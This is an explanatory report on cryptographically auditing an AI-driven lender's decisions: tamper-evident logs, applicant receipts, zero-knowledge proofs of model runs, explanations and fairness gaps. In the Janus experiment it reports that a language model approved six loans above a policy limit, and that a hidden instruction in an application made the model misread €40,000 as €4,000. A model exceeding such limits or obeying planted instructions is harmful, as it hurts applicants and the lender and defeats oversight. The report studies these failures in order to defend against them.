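The easiest failure to catch is a record changed or deleted after the lender has lodged the top value. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a log of 10,000 invented actions by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by calling other software. They attacked the log at ten positions and added one protection at a time. They started with a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before, then added a Merkle tree for every 100 records, and finally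 published the top values on a public blockchain.

| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published top values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% caught | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect edits to the final record or its deletion, because no later record contained its hash. The Merkle tree detects these changes only if the attacker can't also rewrite the top value, so the lender has to send that value somewhere else promptly. Until it does, staff can alter the day's records without leaving a trace. At 100,000 decisions a year, that is about 274 records.

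Lodging the top value every day also limits back-dating. Suppose that in March the lender invents an approval and dates it 10 January. The regulator's value for the end of January covers about 8,500 records. The new record comes after number 16,000, so it must have entered the log after January, whatever date it carries. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) uses the same idea against stolen signing keys. A thief can write any date into a signed receipt, so the software that checks the receipt uses the time the log added it.

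The opposite trick, making a decision in January and logging it in March, leaves nothing suspicious in the log. Detecting it requires evidence from January that the lender had already decided.

### Two versions of one log

A dishonest lender could keep two trees and leave an awkward refusal out of one. It could send the regulator the top value of that tree and give the refused applicant a proof from the other. Every inclusion and consistency proof would be valid within its own tree, so the regulator and the applicant would not notice unless they compared top values.

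They need to compare top values through a channel the lender doesn't control. *Fortress* (2026) describes this problem for services whose users can talk to each other only through the server they are trying to audit, which can intercept the messages that would expose it. The lender's own app would be a bad place to publish the top value for the same reason.

The regulator can solve this by publishing the daily value on its website, where applicants can look it up. Alternatively, independent witnesses can each store the last top value they saw and sign the next one only after checking its consistency proof. If everyone rejects values without the witnesses' signatures, the lender needs the witnesses' help to maintain a second version.

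A public blockchain does the same job when the parties can't agree on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing each entry requires. At the rates they assumed, 365 daily values would cost the lender about $2,500 on Ethereum itself, or under a dollar on one of the cheaper networks built on it.

### Decisions the lender never logged

None of this helps if the lender never adds a decision to the log. An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether it includes every decision the lender made (its coverage).

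*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a lender's log, signatures and lodged top values can't establish that the log is complete. The proof compares two versions of last year that are identical except that, in the second, the lender refused one more applicant without recording it. The log, signatures and lodged top values are the same in both versions, so any test that uses only these must give the same answer for both. One proven omission refutes the lender's claim that the log is complete, but only evidence that the lender doesn't write can confirm it.

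Zhao points out that financial auditing standards separate whether recorded events happened from whether the accounts include every event, and that auditors test the second by tracing outside sources into the books. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over an AI agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. Few agent systems have such an outside log. *Hearsay*, a 2026 benchmark of agents' records, examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them only the software that ran the agent wrote its record.

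For the lender, an outside source could be a web gateway, run by another company, that applications pass through, or a credit bureau that the lender consults about each applicant. An auditor can compare their counts with the number of entries in the log. If the gateway assigns each application a random receipt number, the auditor can also match individual entries without a list of names. The gateway checks don't cover applications that take another route, such as a phone call to a branch.

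Outside evidence also covers approvals better than refusals. An approved loan leaves a payment in another bank's books, while a refusal may leave only a letter. Refusals, which a lender has the most reason to hide, are therefore the hardest decisions to count from outside.

### Receipts for applicants

The applicant can hold the outside evidence themselves. Certificate Transparency's timestamps suggest the design:

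1. When an application arrives, and before any system has assessed it, the lender signs a receipt with a random number and a deadline, and sends it to the applicant.
2. By the deadline, the lender decides and adds the record to the log.
3. The applicant gets the decision, the openings and an inclusion proof, and checks the proof against a top value that the regulator received by the deadline.
4. If there is no valid proof, the applicant gives the receipt to the regulator. The lender's signature shows that it made a promise and broke it.

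The lender must issue receipts before deciding, or it could omit them for refusals it wanted to hide. The deadline prevents it from leaving a decision out until the applicant asks about it. The lender can't show two applicants the same record, because the openings include the ID number.

Not everyone has to check. Treitz gives the formula for the comparable case of browsers that check certificates at random. If each affected person checks with probability p, and the lender leaves out n decisions, the chance that at least one person notices is

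1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the lender leaves 100 refusals out of the log and 1 per cent of applicants check their records. The chance that none of the 100 checks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them discovers the omission.

| Decisions left out | Chance of discovery if 0.1% check | If 1% check | If 5% check | Share who must check for a 95% chance |
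|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

For larger numbers of omitted decisions, the share of people who need to check is roughly 3 divided by the number omitted. Checks by a small share of people can therefore catch a lender that wants to improve its statistics. If 500 people from a minority applied and 200 of them got loans, the lender would have to hide 100 refusals to raise the approval rate from 40 to 50 per cent, and it would probably be found out if 3 per cent of those people checked. These checks offer little protection when the lender wants to hide one person's refusal, so that person has to check for themselves.

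The formula assumes that the omitted applicants are as likely to check as anyone else. A lender that chose whom to omit would pick people who seldom complain or who can't read the language of the letter, so p might be close to zero for them. A consumer group or ombudsman could check for them, and a regulator could sample applicants at random. None of these methods helps someone whom a branch employee turned away before issuing a receipt.

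Experience with the web suggests that voluntary checking will be rare. None of the browsers that Treitz examined runs an inclusion check itself, partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. For users who opt in, Chrome instead sends a random selection of the certificates they encounter to Google for checking. In Treitz's formal analysis, these checks make it possible to catch a log that signs a timestamp for a certificate but never adds it.

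An applicant who asks the lender for a proof also reveals their suspicion. To avoid this, the lender can publish the hashes of all 100,000 lists, which total 3.2 MB. An app can download the whole set, find the applicant's hash and recompute the top value without revealing whose record it is checking.

### Systems that don't act until the record is stored

Records also go missing by accident. A computer may approve a loan and crash before saving the record. Several systems from 2026 prevent this by storing the record first, although most were built for AI agents in general.

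Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. The service writes each decision to a database before answering, and returns an error if it can't. In 70 runs, most of them with a crash, a frozen network, a full disk or some other fault, Shaw sent 155,946 requests and compared every answer with the log. The service gave 125,112 decisions, and none was missing from the log. When Shaw changed a setting so that the database confirmed each write before the data reached the disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions the service had already given. Every hash chain still passed its checks because the lost records were the newest.

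If a system stores the record before sending the decision, the log can contain decisions that never reached the requester, as happened in 287 cases. An auditor reading the lender's log should therefore treat an entry as evidence that the system made a decision, and look elsewhere for evidence that the letter or the money went out.

Janus (Arslan, 2026) is the design closest to our example. It holds back a step, such as a payment, until the log contains the decision that permits it. Arslan ran a language model on 50 invented loan applications, with and without Janus. In one set-up, the €5,000 lending limit was in the lender's policy but missing from the model's instructions, and the model approved six loans above it. The system without Janus paid all six, while Janus blocked them because a separate program compared the amount with the limit. Arslan acknowledges that adding the same simple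 check to the system without Janus would also have blocked them. Janus adds a record of the model's reasons and of the check, which an auditor can verify offline. Verifying a log of 100 million events took 254.5 seconds.

An intact record can still contain a wrong figure. In one application, a hidden instruction made the model read a request for €40,000 as €4,000, and Janus cannot compare the amount with the original text. While designing the experiment, Arslan also found that Janus could count a person's approval of 100 towards a payment of 1,000,000. The log had passed its own audit while the software had this fault.

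| Work | Design | Measured cost | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw | No answer until the decision is in the database | About 45% of server time at low load; 58.5 decisions a second per customer | Nothing shows an action that bypasses the service |
| Arslan | No payment until the decision is in the log | 136 to 162 milliseconds per completed loan | Whoever holds the signing key can write a false history |
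| Beshane | A signed receipt states whether the record has reached the disk | 16 milliseconds per request, against 0.14 without waiting for the disk | Catching a second version takes an outside witness |
| Figuera | The service that an agent contacts signs the receipt | 0.45 milliseconds to make a receipt, 0.28 to check it | No receipt if the agent contacts nobody, and no services issue them yet |
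| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Top values on a public blockchain | 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event | No guarantee that every event reaches the log |

Each figure comes from a single computer, so we can't use them to predict how a bank's systems would perform. But our lender makes only one decision every five minutes on average, and at Shaw's rate a year's decisions would take less than half an hour.

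The guarantee also depends on a setting that controls what happens when the service doesn't answer. In the system Shaw tested, the default is to let the action go ahead and record that this happened. An auditor should ask the lender which setting it uses. Even the strict setting protects only against accidents, because a dishonest lender can run the model through another program that logs nothing.

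### What the log gives away

The log reveals something about people even if nobody opens a commitment. The first hash in an inclusion proof is the hash of the neighbouring record, so a wife's proof might contain the hash of her husband's record if he applied a minute after her. Sharing that hash is harmless as long as the nonces in his commitments stay secret.

Timing can reveal the decision itself. If the model refuses people within seconds but approvals wait for a staff member's signature, anyone who can watch the log grow and knows when a friend applied can tell from the delay what the answer was. If each branch has its own log and a village branch adds only one entry in a day, its neighbours may know whose it is. A later entry that corrects an earlier one shows that somebody complained.

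Encrypting the contents doesn't remove these clues. Figuera encrypts the receipts, but the public log still shows which service signed each one and a reference that links all receipts from the same authorisation. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave the time and the name of the software tool readable.

The lender can add its records once a day in random order, which hides the minute and sequence of its decisions. The log then cannot show which of two decisions on the same day came first. Dummy records would also hide the number of decisions, but they would undermine the count used to check that the log covers every decision, because a lender could pass off a hidden refusal as a dummy.

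## Proving that one decision followed the committed model

A log can show that nobody has altered the record of a loan refusal, but it can't show that the model named in the record made the decision. An auditor could check by rerunning the model on the applicant's inputs, but would then see the applicant's income and postcode, as well as a scoring formula that the lender hides from competitors and from applicants who might game it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can show that it ran the model correctly without revealing the applicant's data or the formula.

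### The parts of a proof

The lender is the prover, who knows something, and the auditor is the verifier, who wants to be convinced. They agree on a public statement, such as "this commitment contains an income of at least 30,000". The lender also has hidden data that make the statement true, in this case the income and the random value r in the commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, list three guarantees that audits of AI models need:

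- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness.** A prover who doesn't know suitable hidden data can't make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the statement is true.

With Pedersen commitments, the soundness guarantee must ensure that the lender knows an opening, not just that one exists. Each commitment has an opening for every possible value, so one with a high income exists even if the applicant earns nothing. But the lender can't know openings for two different incomes unless it has solved the discrete logarithm problem.

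Strictly speaking, most practical systems are "arguments", which Balan and colleagues define as proofs that are sound only against a prover with limited computing power.

### An income above a threshold

Suppose an applicant earns 41,000 and the lender's rule requires at least 30,000. On the day of the decision, the lender published the commitment C = g^41,000 h^r. It can now prove that the income meets the rule:

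1. The auditor divides C by g^30,000. The result is a commitment to the difference, 11,000, with the same r. The auditor doesn't learn the difference.
2. The lender writes 11,000 as 20 binary digits (six zeros, then 10101011111000) and commits to each digit separately. It chooses the 20 random values so that, multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, they add up to r.
3. The auditor raises each digit's commitment to the power 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and multiplies the results. If this gives the commitment from step 1, the digits add up to the difference.
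4. The lender proves that each digit is 0 or 1.

Twenty binary digits can only express numbers from 0 to 1,048,575, so the difference isn't negative and the income is at least 30,000.

We can check the arithmetic in the small group from the earlier example, which uses remainders after dividing by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. If the income is 5, the threshold is 3 and r = 4, the commitment is 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves 16. Dividing by 2³ to subtract the threshold gives 2. The income exceeds the threshold by 2, or "10" in binary. The lender commits to the 1 with a random value of 3, giving 2 × 27 = 54, which leaves 8. It commits to the 0 with a random value of 9, giving 3⁹, which leaves 18. The auditor computes 8² × 18 = 1,152, which leaves 2, the same value as the commitment after dividing by 2³.

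Step 4 is the clever part. A commitment to 0 is simply a power of h, and a commitment to 1 becomes a power of h once you divide it by g. So the lender must show that it knows the exponent in one of these two cases without revealing which. For a single case, take the commitment 18 = 3⁹, where the secret is 9:

1. The lender draws a random number, say 5, and sends 3⁵, which leaves 13.
2. The auditor replies with a random challenge, say 4.
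3. The lender sends 5 + 4 × 9 = 41, which leaves 8 after dividing by 11, the size of the group.
4. The auditor checks that 3⁸ equals 13 × 18⁴. Both leave 6.

If the lender could answer two different challenges after sending the same 13, anyone could subtract the two answers and work out the 9. A lender that doesn't know the 9 can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and has a 1 in 11 chance of getting it. That chance is negligible in the much larger groups used in practice. The auditor learns nothing from the exchange, because anyone can fake it by first choosing the answer 8 and the challenge 4, then computing the 13 that fits.

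The lender applies this trick to the digit by running both cases at once. It fakes the false case with a challenge it chose beforehand and answers the true case honestly. The lender's two challenges must add up to the one the auditor sends, so the lender can choose only one of them in advance. The auditor can't tell which case was faked.

The auditor doesn't have to be present when the lender makes the proof. Under the Fiat–Shamir method, the lender computes the challenge by hashing everything sent so far, and it can't predict the hash in advance. It can store the finished proof with the record, and any auditor can check it later.

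The limit of 20 binary digits matters because −1,000 in this arithmetic equals q − 1,000, which has about 255 binary digits. If the proof allowed that many digits, an income of 29,000 would pass. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving how someone trained a tree-based model, includes an improved comparison step to stop this wrap-around attack.

The statements can also leak personal data. An auditor who may choose any threshold needs only 17 proofs to find the exact value of an income between 0 and 100,000, by halving the range each time. The lender should agree on a short list of thresholds beforehand.

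### Procedural regularity and three commitments

The design for a whole decision comes from Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers. They argued that publishing source code is often unnecessary for accountability, and that it isn't enough either, because people would still wonder whether the published rule was the one used on them. They wanted proof of what they called procedural regularity, meaning that the same procedure applied to everyone and that nobody designed it to disadvantage a particular person. In practice this has four parts:

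- The decider used the same policy for each decision.
- It fixed the policy before it knew whom the policy would affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs could reproduce the decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choices.

Kroll and colleagues have the decider publish separate commitments to the policy, the inputs of a case and its outcome. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that running the committed policy on the committed inputs gives the committed outcome. Our lender would commit to its model and record the commitment in the log before taking applications. It already commits to each applicant's fields, including the score and the decision, on the day it decides.

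If the lender only had to provide commitments, it could fill one with nonsense and, when an auditor asked for an opening, claim to have lost the nonce. An auditor who requires a proof with each decision would detect this immediately, because the lender can't make a valid proof without a real opening.

The auditor also has to count the models, because a lender could commit to a different model for every applicant and still prove that each decision followed its committed model. If every proof includes the model commitment in the clear, the auditor can see how many models there were and when each one entered the log.

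A language model that writes the reason for a refusal normally picks its words partly at random, so the lender could run it again until it produced a reason that sounded harmless. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose deriving every random choice from one recorded number called a seed. The lender would compute the seed from a value it committed to long before, a number the applicant wrote on the form, and an identifier that the lender can't change. Anyone with the seed can replay the run.

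*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for a bank that has to prove its credit scores came from its approved model. Each proof refers to a hash of everything that defines the computation, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), so the old hash no longer matches after any retraining. Each proof also refers to a Merkle tree of approved inputs.

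A bank could keep proving things about the approved model while its live service ran another one, a problem called the "deployment integrity gap". A proof attached to a decision closes the gap for that decision, as long as the applicant can match the proved output to the letter they received. If the other model gave a different answer, the bank would have no valid proof to send. The gap remains when the auditor sees proofs only for test cases.

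Whoever makes the proof must have the weights, so if our lender rents a model from a supplier, only the supplier can prove anything about it. But a supplier that committed to its model could not change it without the lender noticing.

### Turning a model into arithmetic

Proof systems check additions and multiplications of whole numbers and can't run ordinary software, so a developer first rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a list of these steps with every intermediate result. A scorecard that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products needs hardly any rewriting. Comparing the total with a cut-off requires binary digits, as with the income.

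A circuit can have millions of steps, and checking them one at a time would take the auditor longer than running the model. Instead, many systems encode the intermediate results as a polynomial, so that the circuit's rules hold at every step only if two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most. The auditor compares them at one random point out of roughly 10⁷⁶, so a false claim has about a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing. This is why a proof about a long computation can fit into a few kilobytes, although the lender still has to do work for every step.

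A decision tree is a fairly easy case. A tree five levels deep makes five comparisons, such as "is the income below 25,000?", before it reaches an answer. A model that adds up 100 such trees makes 500 comparisons, which take about 10,000 binary digits at 20 digits each. The lender supplies the path through each tree as hidden data, and the proof checks that every comparison on that path belongs to the committed tree.

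Neural network decisions are harder to prove, mainly because they take far more multiplications. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has about 124 million weights and uses nearly all of them for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. Between the multiplications, a network applies functions that are hard to express with addition and multiplication, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For these, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a lookup table. Networks also use fractions, which the circuit has to convert to whole numbers and round again during the computation. For one small credit network, Scaramuzza and colleagues measured 6.7 microseconds for a plain run and about 0.7 seconds for the proof, roughly 100,000 times as long.

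Because of rounding, the proof covers a slightly different model from the original. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the error at up to one part in a thousand. If the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.5, the two models could disagree about applicants between 0.4995 and 0.5005. The simplest solution is to use the rounded model for the real decisions too, which may make them slightly less accurate.

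The choice of hash function also affects how much computation a proof takes. SHA-256 operates on individual bits, and a circuit has to treat each bit as a separate number, so one hash takes tens of thousands of steps. Designers of proof systems prefer hash functions built from additions and multiplications, such as Poseidon. A lender that plans to prove facts about its records should probably use one of these, or Pedersen commitments, from the start.

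### What the proofs cost

Proving a decision made by a small model already takes only modest computing resources. Scaramuzza and colleagues ran their tests on an Apple M4 Pro computer with 48 GB of memory. They tested a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) with 110 parameters and a neural network with 7,800 parameters that was trained on a public set of German credit data. Judging by the number of steps, a 100-tree model should need about as much computing as that network, but this is only an estimate.

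They also timed five image-recognition networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, and each proof took just under eight seconds. These figures aren't reliable enough for a lender to plan around. The largest network does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, and the explanation offered for the similar times is that the software padded all five circuits to the same size, which would have had to be big enough for the largest network. Each timing also comes from a single run meant to test the software around the prover.

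Proofs for language models take minutes. According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of GPT-2 Small on just four tokens took about 73 seconds, and a 32-token proof took about 1.8 times as long. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each half of each layer separately. EZKL, an older tool that makes one proof for the whole computation, ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine with models narrower than GPT-2 Small.

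The best measurement for a larger model is in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which tests a system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Work | Hardware | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Scaramuzza and colleagues | Apple M4 Pro | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds | 21 to 33 KB |
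| Small credit network | Scaramuzza and colleagues | Apple M4 Pro | 0.7 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 21 KB |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 32 processor threads | 73 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-2 Medium, 4 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 32 processor threads | 150 to 158 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-2 Small | *NanoZK* | Projected from smaller models | 14 minutes | – | About 86 KB |
| Llama-2-7B | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Graphics processor | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 183 KB |

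Our lender would need about 21 hours on one desktop computer to prove all 100,000 decisions that the small credit network made last year. The proofs would take up 2.1 GB, and an auditor could check them in about four hours. With Llama-2-7B, making one proof for each applicant would take one graphics processor about 15 months, and the models companies now sell are usually much larger.

According to *DiFR* (2025), zkLLM needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. At that rate, a separate proof for each token of a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. A single proof might cover the whole answer, though, because one pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction at every position.

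Faster methods offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes committing to every internal value of the run with a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opening a few paths through the network. The auditor can check them in 12 milliseconds. But the proof is 3.4 MB and contains some of the model's weights and internal values, so it isn't zero-knowledge. The method also assumes, with support from experiments, that runs of different models can be told apart.

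*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scales to Llama-2-70B by proving only a sample of its 80 layers. If a lender altered one layer and the auditor sampled eight, the chance of catching it would be 10 per cent. The lender must commit to the whole run before anyone draws the sample. If it can calculate the sample itself, it can keep changing irrelevant details until the sample misses the altered layer.

### When a full proof is worth the cost

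Scaramuzza and colleagues compared full proofs with checks that take less computation. They concluded that full proofs suit on-demand audits of a single decision when the auditor wasn't there when it was made, may want to check the evidence again months later, and wants evidence that depends on cryptography alone. For a steady stream of decisions, they prefer proofs of a sample, or secure hardware, which takes much less computation but requires trust in the chip maker.

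With the logistic regression, proving one decision in 1,000 took an average of 1.5 milliseconds per decision, about 400 times less than proving every decision. Each test stream had only 300 decisions, so many streams would contain no proof at that rate. This is presumably why the average for the small network was below the time for running it without proofs.

For a lender with a small model, proving only a sample of decisions saves less than a day of computing a year and leaves the other decisions without proof, so it makes more sense to prove every decision.

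It also makes sense for the lender to make the proof on the day of the decision, because it can't make one after deleting the applicant's openings. An auditor can still check an existing proof after the deletion, since this takes only the proof and the public values. The auditor can confirm that the committed model made the decision, but by then nobody can check whether the inputs were true.

The proofs that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested depend on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so its owner could forge proofs. The researchers accept this risk for audits with a horizon of 5 to 10 years, but a mortgage may run for 25. If the lender puts each proof in its log, the regulator's stored top values will show that the proof existed before such a computer did.

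In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) propose leaving most of the auditing work until someone complains. Several organisations compute jointly on data split among them so that none can read it. The applicant gets a short receipt that ties together the training data, the model, the input and the result. The applicant can later request an audit of the decision, such as an explanation, and the receipt exposes anyone who supplies different data. If a participant sabotages the audit by dropping out, the others learn who it was. This saves computing on decisions that nobody contests, but the lender has to keep the original data until a complaint arrives.

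### Proving that an explanation matches the model

A refused applicant usually wants to know why, but a lender that fears a discrimination claim has a reason to give an explanation that nobody can contest, even if it doesn't reflect what the model did. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built *ExpProof*, a system that proves to the applicant that an explanation came from the committed model.

The explanation comes from a common method called LIME. It generates, say, 300 applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on each, and finds the weighted sum of their features that best approximates the results. The five largest weights are reported, showing for instance that income counted most and postcode came next. A dishonest lender could run a harmless model for this step, or keep redrawing the random applicants until postcode dropped out of the top five.

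Yadav and colleagues prevent the redrawing by generating the neighbours from two random values, one that the lender has committed to and one that the applicant sends, so neither controls the neighbours. The proof then covers the model's answer for each neighbour. Proving every step of the search for the best weighted sum would be slow, so the lender proves only that its result comes very close to a limit, calculated from a formula, that no weighted sum can beat.

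The tests used networks with two layers of 16 units and three standard datasets, two of them about credit. On a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, proofs took about 1.2 minutes to make and 0.11 seconds to check, and were 10.4 KB in size. When an applicant is far below the cut-off, the model refuses all the invented neighbours too, so the explanation is empty. A variant called BorderLIME first looks for the nearest point where the decision changes and explains the model there. Its proofs took 4.85 minutes to make. At 1.2 minutes each, proofs for all 100,000 applicants would take over 80 days on this server, so the lender would probably make them only when someone asks.

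The system doesn't prevent a lender from training its model to discriminate while giving innocent explanations. Yadav and colleagues point out that preventing this would require a proof about the training. When a language model writes the reason for a decision, the lender can prove that the committed model wrote it, but that proof doesn't show that the reason describes how the model reached its decision.

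Explanations can also reveal the inputs that the proof hides. In a simple weighted-sum model, the Shapley value, a popular measure of an input's contribution to the score, equals the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the weight is 0.00001 per euro, the average income is 35,000 euros, and income added 0.06 to the score, the applicant's income must be 41,000 euros. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, Luo and others reconstructed inputs from the explanations given by commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's, and neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. The lender should therefore send the explanation to the applicant, who already knows the inputs, and give the auditor only a commitment to it.

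### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof starts from the inputs that the lender committed to. If a clerk typed an applicant's income as 14,000 instead of 41,000, the lender can still prove that the model correctly refused someone who earns 14,000. The applicant can notice this error from their copy of the openings, but may not spot a mistake in data that came from a credit bureau. If the bureau signed its data, the proof could also cover the signature, with extra computation. That would rule out changes by the lender but not errors by the bureau.

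The model may also be unlawful. A model that refuses everyone from certain postcodes can pass the check every time, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good. They suggest also proving specific properties of the policy, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were reversed. This wouldn't detect a model that ignores sex but uses something closely related to it, because that pattern shows up only in proofs about many decisions.

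The proof covers only the model's output, which a member of staff may then change. The lender can log the output and the final decision as separate fields, with the name of the person who made any change and their reason. Without this record, the lender could explain away any mismatch as a human override. The auditor can use the log to count how often staff depart from the model, but cannot tell whether they thought about the cases where they agreed with it.

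Bugs in the circuit are the hardest problem to notice. Suppose a developer forgets step 4 of the income proof, which checks that every digit is 0 or 1. For an income of 29,000, the lender can then use −1,000 as the last "digit" and 0 for all the others. The digits still add up to the difference, so the auditor accepts a false statement. Ordinary testing won't reveal this, because every honest proof works. An auditor has to read the circuit and prepare the checking software from it, instead of accepting the lender's software. This is possible under Yadav and colleagues' assumption that the structure of the model is public and only the weights are secret.

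Some proof systems also need public parameters generated from a secret number, and anyone who knows that number can forge proofs. The experiments in *Seal, Then Sample* used parameters generated on the researchers' own machine, which is fine for measuring speed, but a lender must not generate its own. It should use parameters from a public ceremony in which many people each contribute part of the secret, so that nobody knows all of it as long as one of them deletes their part.

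Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs still had no widely adopted standard. For now, an auditor who accepts them will need someone who can read each lender's own circuit.

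## Proving fairness across many decisions

Finding out whether a lender's model turns down women more often than men requires counting its decisions across many applicants. The lender can prove the result of the count without showing the auditor any applications.

### The approval-rate gap

The simplest measure is the approval-rate gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

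gap = |a₁ ÷ n₁ − a₂ ÷ n₂|

The lender approves a₁ of the n₁ applicants in one group and a₂ of the n₂ applicants in the other. If it approves 600 of 1,000 men and 550 of 1,000 women, the approval rates are 60 and 55 per cent, and the gap is 5 percentage points.

Another 2,000 applicants would give a somewhat different gap even if the model stayed the same. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

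1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 points, so the model's underlying gap could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.7 and 9.3 points. With 50,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points.

This margin matters when the auditor counts only a sample of decisions, or wants to predict how the model will treat next year's applicants. If the auditor has counted all of last year's decisions and only wants to know what the lender did, the 5-point gap is exact and needs no margin.

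The gap may also exist because the women in the file had lower incomes on average. Some researchers therefore compare approval rates only among people who would repay a loan, a measure they call equal opportunity. But a lender finds out who repays only after lending, so it can't tell which of the people it refused would have repaid.

To prove that the gap in approval rates is within a public limit, the lender commits to each applicant's group along with the decision (assuming, for now, that it knows the group). The proof counts the applicants (n₁ and n₂) and approvals (a₁ and a₂) in the two groups. The circuit can avoid division by checking that |a₁n₂ − a₂n₁| is at most the limit times n₁n₂. In the example, with a limit of 5 percentage points, both sides equal 50,000, so the lender just passes.

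A lender can approve the same share of two groups and still treat people badly. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that approves equal shares but picks the most creditworthy members of one group and the least creditworthy members of the other. Those badly chosen borrowers could later serve as an excuse to discriminate against their whole group. Individual fairness instead requires that two applicants who are alike in every relevant respect get the same answer, whatever group they belong to.

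### Proofs about training

One approach is to audit the model where it was made. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAUDIT, which works as follows:

1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random bits fixes the order in which training uses the examples, so the developer can't choose it.
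3. The developer proves each training step, including how far the model's answers were from the right ones and how the weights changed as a result.
4. The developer publishes a commitment to the final weights.

After that, an auditor can ask any question that a program could answer from the data and the weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. The auditor learns the answer and the model's architecture, but not its weights.

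The cheapest proof of training that stayed within 1 per cent of ordinary accuracy cost an estimated $282 in rented computing. An audit of demographic disparity cost $108, or about 10 cents per item, and an auditor can check each proof in about 10 milliseconds. That audit used 1,020 photographs of flowers, which have no demographics, so the $108 indicates only the cost of the computing. An audit that trained a small film-recommendation model twice, to see what would have changed, cost $8,456.

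Lenders are more likely to use a weighted sum or a set of decision trees than an image network. *ZKBoost* covers trees made with XGBoost, a popular training program. For logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) reports that proving takes about 4,000 times as long as training on a 4 GB dataset, so a one-minute training run would take nearly three days to prove.

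Policharla also explains why an auditor might want to examine training. US law lets health insurers base premiums only on location, age, tobacco use, plan type and whether the plan covers dependants. But location and age, together with household income and the number of dependants, are often good clues to a person's sex and race, so leaving sex and race out of the data doesn't stop them from influencing the model.

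*Confidential-PROFITT* proves that the training method itself was fair. It works for decision trees and uses training algorithms designed for such proofs. The argument for this approach is that the result of testing a finished model can depend heavily on which people are in the test.

That is a problem, but training proofs have a similar one because the developer supplies the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAUDIT offers no protection if someone has manipulated the data. Even with honest data, a model that learned from last decade's applicants may treat this year's applicants differently, so the auditor needs to see how it behaves on people it didn't learn from.

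### Fix the model first, then draw the test cases

The test closest to our lender's situation uses real mortgage applications. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) started from US guidance on how banks should manage model risk. They drew 32,768 applications from data that American lenders reported for 2022 and proved the approval-rate gap in 32 batches of 1,024. Each batch took under four seconds, and the combined gap came within 0.29 points of the true figure for all their held-back test data. At that speed, our lender's 100,000 applications would take under seven minutes.

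The team had to split the rows into batches because a single circuit that added them all up overflowed after a few thousand, and a version that added them in a tree was exact but would not compile in a reasonable time. They also found that a special code mixed in with the ordinary values had distorted both the proofs and the gap, so they published the rule they used to clean the data. An auditor should ask for that rule, since a lender that can choose which rows to clean can influence the result.

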